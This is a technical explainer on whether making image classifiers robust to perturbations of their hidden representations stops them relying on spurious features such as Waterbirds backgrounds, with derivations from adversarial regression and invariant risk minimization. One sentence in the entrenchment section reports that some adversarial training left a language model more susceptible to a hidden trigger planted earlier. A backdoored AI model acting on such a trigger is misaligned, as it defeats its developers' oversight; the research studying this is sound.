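# Does making a model robust in concept space prevent it from relying on spurious internal shortcuts?

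## What it means to be robust in concept space

Each layer of a neural network that classifies images turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The vector of numbers at a given layer is the model's *representation* of the image at that point. A model is robust in concept space if its answer stays the same when the representation moves a limited distance, either in an arbitrary direction or along one that represents something a person could name, such as the background of a photograph. Developers can train for this property by disturbing the representation and teaching the model to give the right answer anyway. Whether a model trained this way also relies on the right features is a separate question.

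*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the waterbirds include albatrosses, pelicans and mallards, the backgrounds show either oceans and lakes or forests, and 95% of the training birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the test set, each class is split evenly between water and land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the training groups as 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

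The shape of the bird is a *core feature* because it determines the correct answer wherever the bird stands. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the answer in the training data without determining it. A decision rule that uses the background instead of the bird is a *shortcut*. Terms vary widely between research communities. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, treat "shortcut learning", "spurious correlation" and the "Clever Hans effect" as names for one problem. The last is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of on the lungs. They attribute shortcut learning partly to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use features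 that are easy to fit when several would work.

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, but only half of the test images. Its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, would be zero, because it would misclassify every waterbird on land. Real networks rely only partly on the background. Roder and Schweighofer trained a standard image network in the ordinary way and measured 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% on the worst group, so the network had learned something about birds but still relied on the background.

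### Concepts as directions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information" that one can recognise across contexts. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so single neurons are a poor place to look for concepts. Much of the field works instead with the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in the space of representations. The projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in a representation $h$. Barez and colleagues find good support for the claim that some concepts have such directions (the weak version of the hypothesis) and substantial evidence against the claim that all do (the strong version).

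A common recipe for finding a *concept direction*, which Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) set out in *MidSteer*, takes the difference between two averages:

$$s = \mathbb{E}[h \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid C=0]$$

Here $C$ indicates whether the concept is present. For the background, $s$ is the average representation of images with water behind the bird minus the average for images with land behind it. *Concept space* is the representation described by directions like $s$ instead of by pixels or single neurons.

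That a direction exists does not mean the model does anything with it. A feature is *encoded* if one can read it from the representation, and *used* if changing it changes the output. Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict the feature from the representation. A bird classifier might pass a probe for "water" with a perfect score while its later layers give that information no weight at all. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) made this point against a then common reading of probe results and proposed a test of use: remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If $w$ is the direction the probe has found, the representation without it is

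$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after a feature is removed does not prove the model wasn't using it, because the network may contain a second copy. A drop in performance can also mislead if the removal damaged a neighbouring concept. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address the difference between what a model encodes and what it uses by building a language model whose computation passes through named concept directions from the start. Nearly every model in use lacks that structure, so researchers have to determine by experiment which encoded concepts it uses.

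### From ordinary training to the min-max objective

Split the model into two parts, $f$, which turns an image $x$ into a representation, and $g$, which turns the representation into an answer. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the total error on the training data small:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i L\big(g(f(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $L$ is large when the answer is far from the correct label $y_i$. Nothing in the formula refers to the reason for an answer. *Adversarial training* adds a second optimization inside the first. In the notation of Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, slightly condensed:

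$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

For each image, the inner step searches for the change $\delta_i$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that maximizes the model's error. The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the error under that change. The procedure alternates between the two steps, and both use gradients. The label $y_i$ stays fixed, so the procedure assumes that no change of size $\epsilon$ or less alters the correct answer.

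*Latent adversarial training* keeps everything and moves the perturbation to a hidden layer:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Some of the perturbed representations correspond to no image, because $f$ cannot produce every vector. Casper and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it lets the search find faults for which nobody has found a triggering input. They want to guard against failures that developers did not foresee, rather than against an attacker with access to the hidden layers. They clip each perturbed representation to the range of values in the current batch to keep the search away from meaningless representations.

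The size limit $\epsilon$ has a stable meaning in pixels, but in a hidden layer the model can change the scale on which it is measured. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an early study of adversarial training, found that networks with unbounded hidden activations made those activations very large, so a perturbation of fixed size hardly mattered. A model can therefore become more robust by this measure without changing which features it uses.

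### Three operations that share a name

Work on robustness to concept changes covers at least three procedures, and they put quite different demands on a model.

The latent min-max objective above uses a *worst-case perturbation in any direction*. To do well under it, a model must ignore every sufficiently short movement of the representation, whatever feature it changes. The objective treats shape and background the same way because it has no information about which is spurious. Only the distance between a feature's values protects it from the perturbation.

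A *perturbation along one named concept, with the label held fixed*, is a much more targeted requirement. The developer picks the background direction, replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha s$ for some amount $\alpha$, and keeps "waterbird" as the correct answer. Once the same bird has appeared with both backgrounds, the background no longer predicts the label, so the model must ignore it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes this kind of fine-tuning, which adds the direction of an unwanted artifact at a chosen layer. The best layer seemed to depend on how complex the artifact was; for a simple pattern overlaid on jigsaw puzzles, it was the input itself. Delzer and Bender describe a related method that leaves the representation unchanged and penalizes the model for any sensitivity to the artifact's direction. Both methods depend on a person naming the right concept, because applying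 them to the shape direction would train the classifier to ignore birds.

*Concept ablation* removes the component along the concept direction altogether. With $s$ scaled to length one, Gaintseva and colleagues write it as

$$h \mapsto h - \langle h, s \rangle\, s$$

and prove that, if the representation has zero mean and uncorrelated components of equal variance, no other affine map removes the linear trace of the concept with less disturbance to the rest. Here the model does not learn to disregard the background so much as do without it. The distinction matters during training. If $g$ is a linear readout, its weight on the background direction receives no gradient while that component is zero, so the old reliance can return intact when the ablation is lifted. A model that has trained on both backgrounds with the same label has had a reason to reduce that weight.

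### A wide margin around the wrong rule

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) defines robustness in concept space as the length of the smallest change to a model's concepts that flips its prediction. By that definition, a classifier that relies entirely on the wrong concepts can still be very robust.

Suppose the representation of a bird image has just two coordinates. The shape coordinate is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the background coordinate is +3 for water and −3 for land. It is reasonable to assume a larger spread for the background because, as Roder and Schweighofer note, backgrounds tend to have simple features and often dominate the image. One classifier uses only the sign of the background coordinate, and another uses only the sign of the shape coordinate. The training and test sets have the same proportions as those in the Waterbirds dataset.

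| | Background-only classifier | Shape-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 95% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test images | 50% | 100% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| Smallest movement that flips an answer | 3 | 1 |
| Training accuracy under the worst movement of length 2 | 95% | 0% |
| Training accuracy after a shift to the opposite background | 5% | 100% |
| Result of ablating the background | same answer for every image | 100% accuracy |

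The background-only classifier is three times as robust as the classifier that looks at the bird, but it is wrong about every waterbird in a forest, and no movement shorter than 3 will correct those errors. With a size limit of 2, a min-max procedure that counted errors would select the background-only classifier. With a limit of one half, it would select the one that looks at the bird, because movements that small don't change either classifier's answers. How such limits affect the weight that a trained model gives each feature is a question for theory, but this two-coordinate case already shows that we can't generally infer from a model's robustness that it relies on the right features.

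Even a test that perturbs the right concept will pass a model that relies only on that concept if the perturbation is too small. A shift of 2 along the background direction does not change the background-only classifier's answers. Only a shift of more than 3 exposes the shortcut, and turning a typical lake into a typical forest takes a shift of 6.

The limit of 2 creates another problem because it lets the search move a waterbird's shape coordinate from +1 to −1. The representation is then that of a landbird, but the loss still counts "waterbird" as correct, so training penalizes the model for responding to the core feature. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) identified the general failure, in which a network responds too little to meaningful changes, as the counterpart of the more familiar oversensitivity to meaningless ones.

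*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows with handwritten digits that a robust model can ignore changes that matter. The model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues then made changes within that limit that led human labellers to see a different digit. The model agreed with the humans on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand, because the guarantee often held it to its original answer after the digit had changed. Tramèr and colleagues attribute such behaviour to "overly-robust" features, which predict a dataset's labels and survive perturbation but do not solve the task the dataset is supposed to represent. Their experiments concern pixels, but the argument also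 applies to hidden layers wherever distance does not correspond to difference in meaning. The backgrounds in Waterbirds fit their description of overly-robust features well.

Even a model that scores well on a concept-based measure can rely on a spurious shortcut. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, attach concept detectors to trained networks and search for image changes that break a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They report how often models satisfy the rules but choose not to use this as their main measure. If the detectors never find red or octagonal, the rule holds automatically, so a network that classifies by a coloured patch in the corner can score perfectly.

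### Two hypotheses and how to tell them apart

The hopeful hypothesis is that perturbation favours core features. Casper and colleagues reason that deeper layers hold compressed, abstract versions of the concepts a model uses, so a search in those layers can trigger a fault that would be hard to find by searching inputs, and training can then remove it. In the bird classifier, the search would shift the background coordinate wherever that made the answer wrong, and the model would come to depend on shape because shape held up better. Whether that last step happens has to be tested empirically, and it fails in the two-coordinate example.

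The rival hypothesis is *entrenchment*, meaning that training leaves an unwanted feature stronger or harder to remove. Perturbing the representation while keeping the label fixed rewards whatever feature currently produces the label, which is the background on 95% of the training images. The easiest defence may then be to move the two backgrounds further apart in the representation and classify as before. Casper and colleagues report a similar effect in a language model, where some configurations of adversarial training, in the input or in a hidden layer, made the model more susceptible to a hidden trigger planted in it earlier.

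The first hypothesis gains support if worst-group accuracy rises without a matching fall elsewhere, and if swapping the background changes fewer answers than it did before training. Removing the shape direction should also hurt performance more than it did before. Entrenchment gains support if robustness rises while worst-group accuracy stalls or drops, if the background direction influences the output more, or if later training needs more counterexamples to remove the shortcut. Higher accuracy under perturbation doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict it. A lower probe score for the background isn't enough either, because it measures what the model encodes rather than what it relies on.

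Either result needs a control, since extra training on noisy representations may have its own effects. Casper and colleagues compare their method with random perturbations of the same size. Dankworth and colleagues also train on perturbations that push towards their rules instead of against them, to check that the direction matters.

The composition of the training data matters at least as much. Waterbirds contains 240 images that contradict the background rule, and a model already learns something from them under ordinary training. When Roder and Schweighofer removed them, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. Without those images, the background rule and the shape rule fit the training labels equally well, so an improvement over 33.4% that random noise does not reproduce would be hard to attribute to anything but the perturbation.

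## What theory predicts about worst-case perturbations

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the background-only classifier was more robust because the background values were further apart than the shape values. Background can gain weight even when its values are no further apart. Suppose shape is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background is +1 for water and −1 for land. Shape always gives the right answer, and background agrees with it in 95% of cases. The inner search of adversarial training may move each representation by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.2.

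The shape-only classifier again has its boundary at distance 1 from every case, so the search can flip every answer. A second classifier adds the two coordinates and uses the sign of the sum. When the coordinates agree, the sum is 2 or −2 and the boundary is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ away, which is too far for the search to reach. When they disagree, the sum is zero and the classifier gives no answer. The second classifier remains correct under the search in 95% of cases, so a min-max procedure selects it over the shape-only classifier.

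The procedure does not need equal weights; a smaller weight on background is enough. If shape has weight 1 and background has weight $t$, the distance to the boundary on agreeing cases is $(1+t)/\sqrt{1+t^2}$, which passes 1.2 once $t$ exceeds 0.23. With $t = 0.25$, the classifier still gets every unperturbed case right, so its worst-group accuracy is perfect. Its reliance on background shows only in the distance to the boundary on disagreeing cases, which falls from 1 at $t = 0$ to 0.73.

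The background helps because a Euclidean limit forces the perturbation to be split between two coordinates. If each coordinate has its own limit instead, the perturbation can change both by the full amount. The adding classifier then fails at a limit of 1, as does the shape-only classifier. Below 1, the shape-only classifier is better because it also correctly classifies the 5% of examples where shape and background disagree.

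A limit of 1.2 is large, since a perturbation of that size can move a bird's shape past the midpoint between the two kinds. In regression, the same shift towards relying on the background appears at much smaller limits.

### A theorem for linear regression

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyse a linear model that predicts a number instead of a class. The features $X$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The correct output is $Y = \theta^{*\top}X + W$, where $W$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The vector $\theta^*$ is zero on every spurious feature, so ordinary training with unlimited data would end with no reliance on them at all. Adversarial training minimizes

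$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon}\big(Y - \theta^\top(X+\delta)\big)^2\Big]$$

The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the perturbation's size: $p=1$ adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, $p=2$ gives the Euclidean length, and $p=\infty$ takes the largest absolute change to any one coordinate.

The proof begins by removing the inner maximum. Write $r = Y - \theta^\top X$ for the error without perturbation. A perturbation shifts this error by $-\theta^\top\delta$. By Hölder's inequality the shift is at most $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and some permitted $\delta$ attains that size with either sign. The worst choice always enlarges the error, so

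$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon}\big(r - \theta^\top\delta\big)^2 = \big(|r| + \epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2$$

The limit on the perturbation has become a penalty on the weights, and how we measure the perturbation determines how we measure the weights. The distances below come from the bird example.

| Limit on the perturbation | Shape-only classifier: distance to boundary | Equal weights: distance where shape and background agree | Penalty on the weights |
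|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes ($p=1$) | 1 | 2 | Largest single weight |
| Euclidean length ($p=2$) | 1 | 1.41 | Euclidean length |
| Largest single change ($p=\infty$) | 1 | 1 | Sum of absolute weights |

Multiplying out the square and averaging gives

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] + 2\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\,\mathbb{E}|r| + \epsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2$$

The error $r = (\theta^*-\theta)^\top X + W$ is a sum of Gaussian terms, so it is itself Gaussian, with variance

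$$\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^*) + \sigma_w^2$$

The mean absolute value of such a variable is $c\,\sigma_\theta$, with $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$. Substituting this gives Theorem 1 of Moayeri and colleagues, here in multiplied-out form:

$$L(\theta) = \sigma_\theta^2 + 2c\,\epsilon\,\sigma_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert_q + \epsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_q^2$$

The first term is smallest at $\theta^*$, and the other two penalise large weights. Moayeri and colleagues prove that the expression is convex, so any point where its slope is zero is a minimum.

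For a Euclidean limit, setting the slope to zero and collecting terms leads to

$$(\Sigma + \lambda I)\,\theta = \Sigma\theta^*, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\epsilon^2 + c\,\epsilon\,\sigma_\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert_2}{1 + c\,\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2/\sigma_\theta}$$

This is the equation of ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes the squared length of the weights. In ridge regression the user chooses $\lambda$, but here it depends on the perturbation limit, the noise and the solution itself.

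Give shape and background variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and let only shape determine the output, so that $\theta^* = (1, 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the equation reads

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1.5\end{pmatrix}\theta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and its solution is about $(0.53, 0.25)$. The penalty has made shape expensive to rely on, and the background recovers some of the lost prediction at a lower price, because two moderate weights are shorter than one large weight that does the same work. When shape and background are both +1, this model outputs 0.78. When shape is +1 and background −1, it outputs 0.29. The model with weights $(1,0)$ outputs 1 in both cases.

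For a general correlation $\rho$, the weight on background relative to the weight on shape is

$$\frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1} = \frac{\lambda\rho}{1+\lambda-\rho^2}$$

This ratio rises towards $\rho$ as $\lambda$ increases. The background weight itself peaks at 0.25, near $\lambda=0.6$, and then shrinks, but the shape weight shrinks faster.

How much this matters depends on the size of the perturbation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a limit of $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives the background only about 2% as much weight as shape. A small perturbation of a feature that predicts the output almost perfectly therefore does little harm in this model. The background gets 47% as much weight as shape at $\epsilon \approx 0.87$, which corresponds to $\lambda=0.5$, and all the weights reach zero near $\epsilon = 1.6$.

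Moayeri and colleagues computed the same effect with five features, two of them core. The share of squared weight on spurious features rose with $\epsilon$ under both the Euclidean limit and the limit on the sum of changes. They also compared a model restricted to core features with one that could use all five, before and after adding random noise to the relations between the features. The five-feature model was consistently more vulnerable to that shift, even in settings where it had predicted better before it.

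### More weights than examples

The penalty does not depend on the assumptions of Gaussian features and unlimited data. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) use the same identity on finite datasets in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. They prove that when a linear model has more weights than training examples, adversarial training with perturbations below a certain size selects the solution that fits every example exactly with the smallest weights, measured by the same penalty.

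Their result implies that when training data contains no counterexamples, robustness can favor background over shape. If shape and background always agree, every training case gives the same constraint, $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$, and the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the background takes the values ±3 instead, the constraint becomes $\theta_1 + 3\theta_2 = 1$ and the smallest solution is $(0.1, 0.3)$, in which background supplies 90% of the output. If the perturbation is limited per coordinate, the best solution is $(0, 1/3)$, which ignores shape entirely.

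In linear regression, gradient descent from zero weights reaches the same Euclidean solution without adversarial training, so a small Euclidean perturbation would neither remove nor strengthen the shortcut. For the version of Waterbirds without the 240 images whose backgrounds contradict their labels, linear theory gives no reason to expect that perturbation alone would make the model rely on the bird.

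### Scale decides under a per-coordinate limit

With $p=\infty$ the penalty is the sum of absolute weights, as in the lasso, a regression method known for setting many weights to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues compared training on worst-case perturbations with the lasso, using records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. As the penalty grew, the weights changed in almost the same way under both methods.

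The lasso-like penalty produces a threshold. Setting the slope of $L$ to zero now gives

$$\Sigma(\theta^* - \theta) = \kappa\, g$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive number and $g$ has one entry per feature: the sign of the weight if the weight is nonzero, and any value between −1 and 1 if it is zero. Let the background have standard deviation $s$, keep that of shape at 1, and try a solution $(a, 0)$ that ignores the background. The shape row requires $1 - a = \kappa$. The background row requires $\rho s(1-a) = \kappa g_2$, hence $g_2 = \rho s$. That is permissible only if $\rho s \le 1$.

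Background therefore gets weight exactly when its scale is more than $1/\rho$ times that of shape. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, the threshold is 1.25. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically when they multiplied the spurious features by a growing factor. They attribute this to large-scale features keeping their correlation under perturbations big enough to corrupt the core features.

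Under a Euclidean limit, there is no such threshold. The model puts some weight on the background at any scale, and the scale only changes how much. At $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho=0.8$, the background contributes 17% as much as shape when its scale is 0.5, 47% when the scales are equal, and 96% when its scale is 3.

### When perturbation reduces the shortcut

In the regression model, ordinary training already ignores the background, so perturbation can only increase reliance on it. Real classifiers rarely ignore the background after ordinary training. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a classification problem in which ordinary training does use the shortcut, and finds conditions under which perturbation reduces reliance on it.

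In their model, the shape feature of a waterbird varies around a centre $\mu_1$, and that of a landbird around $-\mu_1$. The background feature varies around $\mu_2$ or $-\mu_2$, and its sign matches the label with probability $\zeta$. Both have Gaussian noise. The *separability* of a feature is

$$m_i = \mu_i^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i$$

which measures how far its two clusters lie apart relative to their spread. Because the clusters overlap, shape alone sometimes gives the wrong answer, and a classifier can raise its training accuracy by consulting the background as well.

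For clean data, the best linear classifier weights the features by $\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1$ and $\tau\,\Sigma_2^{-1}\mu_2$, and $\tau$ satisfies

$$\tau = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta} - \frac{m_1 m_2\,\tau}{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}\right)$$

A stronger correlation increases $\tau$, but its effect on accuracy also depends on which feature is easier to tell apart. At $\zeta = 0.95$, with both separabilities equal to 1, the formula implies 58% accuracy on birds whose background suggests the wrong class. If the background's separability rises to 4, that accuracy drops to 28%, which is worse than guessing. If shape has a separability of 4 and the background 1, accuracy is 94%.

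Adversarial training is hard to analyse because it recomputes its perturbations at every step. Wang and colleagues analyse a two-stage proxy instead. They fit a classifier to clean data, perturb each example once in the direction that most reduces that classifier's margin, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed examples. They then compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which background and label are unrelated.

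For a perturbation of 0.01 and feature centres between 0.5 and 3, they report the following:

- A per-coordinate perturbation can improve accuracy on the balanced test data when the correlation is moderate, over a broad range of separabilities.
- Under a severe correlation it can still help if shape is more separable than background.
- Under a severe correlation with a more separable background, both per-coordinate and Euclidean perturbations can reduce accuracy.
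- Euclidean perturbations bring no consistent gain anywhere. Wang and colleagues attribute the scattered improvements in their simulations to noise.

The lasso-like penalty may explain the difference. It grows by the same amount for every unit of weight, so it favours concentrating weight on the feature that adds more margin per unit. If that feature is shape, the model puts less weight on the background. A Euclidean penalty favours spreading weight over both.

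Simulations with two Gaussian features matched the formulas, as did simulations that recomputed the perturbation at each training step. But the formulas use a tiny perturbation, so they establish the direction of the effect more than its size. Wang and colleagues also note that separability is hard to measure in real data. Waterbirds is probably an unfavourable case because it has a 95% correlation and backgrounds that networks learn easily, but this is a guess based on the dataset's description.

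The two theories are compatible because they address different situations. Moayeri and colleagues' theorem describes what perturbation adds when a model has no reason to use the background, while Wang and colleagues analyze what it changes when the model does have a reason. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot explain why per-coordinate training seemed to make some of their own image networks rely less on spurious features than ordinarily trained ones.

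### The cost of changing each feature

So far every feature has been equally easy to perturb. Suppose instead that the search can move some features more cheaply than others. The ridge equation keeps its form, except that each feature gets its own penalty, larger for features that are cheaper to change. With penalties $\lambda_1$ on shape and $\lambda_2$ on background, the ratio of their weights is

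$$\frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1} = \frac{\lambda_1\rho}{1+\lambda_2-\rho^2}$$

In this model, the reliance on background comes entirely from perturbing shape, because the penalty on shape, $\lambda_1$, is in the numerator of the background weight. If the search can perturb only shape, with $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and a correlation of 0.8, the weights on shape and background become $(0.42, 0.47)$, so background counts for more than shape. If the search can perturb only background, the weights stay at $(1, 0)$. This favours perturbing a named spurious concept over perturbing in every direction, provided that someone knows which concept is spurious or can infer it from how features behave across different parts of the data, as invariance learning tries to do.

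A similar calculation appears in *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026), which considers US health insurers that report extra diagnoses to get higher payments from the government. The manipulation leaves a patient's true cost of care unchanged, just as adversarial training leaves the label unchanged. The paper shows that the best zero-intercept predictor on a given set of features solves a ridge problem with larger penalties on the features that are easier to manipulate.

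In one example from Kaur and colleagues, insurers can manipulate a predictive feature. A correlated proxy is harder to manipulate but has no direct weight in the best ordinary predictor. When the correlation and the manipulability are high enough, the best choice is to drop the predictive feature and keep the proxy. Kaur and colleagues recommend such substitutions, which is sensible for a payment formula whose correlations persist. In a bird classifier that will encounter new backgrounds, the same substitution would entrench reliance on a spurious proxy.

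The result is different when the spurious feature is the easier one to change. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, model loan applicants who alter their features to get approval. In their example, income affects whether an applicant can repay, while education may predict repayment only because both reflect socioeconomic status. They simulated classifiers trained on data collected before applicants reacted. When the spurious feature was much easier to change, the classifier that used all features did far worse than the one restricted to causal features. When the causal feature was much easier to change, the classifier that used all features did slightly better, since the spurious feature remained informative.

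Góis and colleagues also searched for the classifier that performs best after applicants have reacted. As the applicants' budget grew, that classifier put less weight on the spurious feature, and eventually none. A growing Euclidean budget has the opposite effect in the theorem of Moayeri and colleagues.

Much of the difference comes from how the labels are treated. An applicant who raises her income becomes more likely to repay, so the correct label changes with the feature. If the label in the regression model also moved with the core features, the perturbation would shift the error by $(\theta^*-\theta)^\top\delta$ instead of $-\theta^\top\delta$. The penalty would then depend on the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, and $\theta^*$ would be the best choice at every $\epsilon$. That model is therefore pulled towards the background because its label stays fixed when the feature that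 determines it is perturbed.

Góis and colleagues prove that a purely causal classifier can reach zero error, but they assume that hidden factors affect the outcome only within a bounded range of the causal features and that applicants are able to move outside that range. Their tests use simulated outcomes, sometimes combined with real credit records.

### From inputs to concept space

All the theorems above concern features that go directly into a linear model. If a trained encoder is frozen, its representation $h$ can replace $X$. A linear readout trained on perturbed representations is then subject to the penalty $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, whatever the encoder computes. Only the exact formula for the average loss depends on the Gaussian assumption.

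*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) applies a linear model to a fixed transformation of the input, perturbs the transformed features, and solves the inner maximization exactly. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the loss under input perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) objects that a Euclidean boundary in feature space is often over-conservative, meaning that it guards against feature changes that input perturbations couldn't produce. For the bird classifier, training could then penalize reliance on shape because of changes to the shape coordinate that no small change to an image would cause.

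Moayeri and colleagues assume that core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates, which they name as a limitation of their theorem. In a frozen model's hidden layer, the two concept directions may overlap. In the ±1 example with 95% agreement, suppose the directions have length 1 and meet at 60 degrees. A readout that ignores the background must be perpendicular to the background direction, so the distance from each example to its boundary is 0.87, down from 1 when the concept directions are perpendicular. For a readout along the sum of the two directions, the distance on agreeing cases rises from 1.41 to 1.73. Such overlap would push a min-max procedure further toward the shortcut than the theorem suggests.

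Once the encoder can also train, the theorems no longer determine the outcome, and what follows is inference from their formulas. The encoder can change the scale of its features. If it enlarges the whole representation, as networks with unbounded activations did in the early study of adversarial training, the penalty fades. If it enlarges only some features, the result depends on which ones. In the ridge example, with $\lambda$ held at 0.5, tripling the scale of shape changes the weights on shape and background from $(0.53, 0.25)$ to $(0.91, 0.05)$ in the original units, as the hopeful hypothesis predicts. Tripling the scale of background instead gives $(0.44, 0.42)$, which is entrenchment.

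Many networks normalize their hidden layers, which prevents representations from growing without limit. Suppose that every representation in the ±1 example must keep its length of $\sqrt{2}$. An encoder that discards the background and uses the whole length for shape puts every case at distance 1.41 from the boundary, including the 5% where shape and background disagree. An encoder that keeps both coordinates at equal scale, with equal weights in the readout, reaches that distance only on the 95% where they agree. The best solution is therefore to use shape alone, so the Euclidean argument for using the background no longer holds.

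That conclusion assumes that the encoder can extract shape cleanly and that training finds the best solution. An encoder that uses its whole length for background also reaches distance 1.41 in 95% of cases, so only the 5% that are counterexamples distinguish it from an encoder that uses shape, as in ordinary training. If background is easier to learn, gradient descent may enlarge the background component first.

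## What invariance learning adds

Suppose a bird's shape agrees with its label in 90% of the training images because the labellers made some mistakes. The background also agrees with the label in 90% of the images, and the two kinds of disagreement are independent. Swapping shape and background leaves this distribution unchanged, so it provides no basis for preferring shape, however many images a developer collects. Which feature the model relies on then depends on something else, such as which is easier to fit or, under worst-case perturbation, which has the larger scale.

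Now suppose the images came from two equally large collections. Shape agrees with the label in 90% of the images in both, while background agrees in 95% of one and 85% of the other. Pooling the collections gives the same symmetrical distribution as before, but keeping them separate shows that only the background's relation to the label varies. Each collection is an *environment*, a part of the training data in which the spurious feature relates to the label differently than it does elsewhere.

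Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that researchers routinely discard this information. The makers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shuffled the images so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also hid which features were stable from one writer to the next.

In a small example from the same paper, a cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the output $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. A regression of $Y$ on both features gives the cause a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and the effect a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment where $\sigma^2 = 10$, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one where $\sigma^2 = 20$. A regression on the cause alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments, and is the only regression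 using at least one feature whose weights don't change between them.

Minimizing the worst error across the environments would not find that regression. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, any solution to this problem is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. Here, a regression fitted to any such average puts a large weight on the effect. Robustness across the training environments protects a model against new mixtures of them, but not against an environment where the spurious relation disappears.

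### The objective and its penalty

Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation $\Phi$ on which one readout $w$ is the best possible in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If $\Phi$ retained the background in the bird example, the best readout would give the background more weight in the 95% collection than in the 85% one, so no single $w$ would satisfy both constraints. For squared error, the constraint means that the average label at each value of $\Phi$ is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

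Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes the objective hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself, fix the readout at the number 1, and add a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2$$

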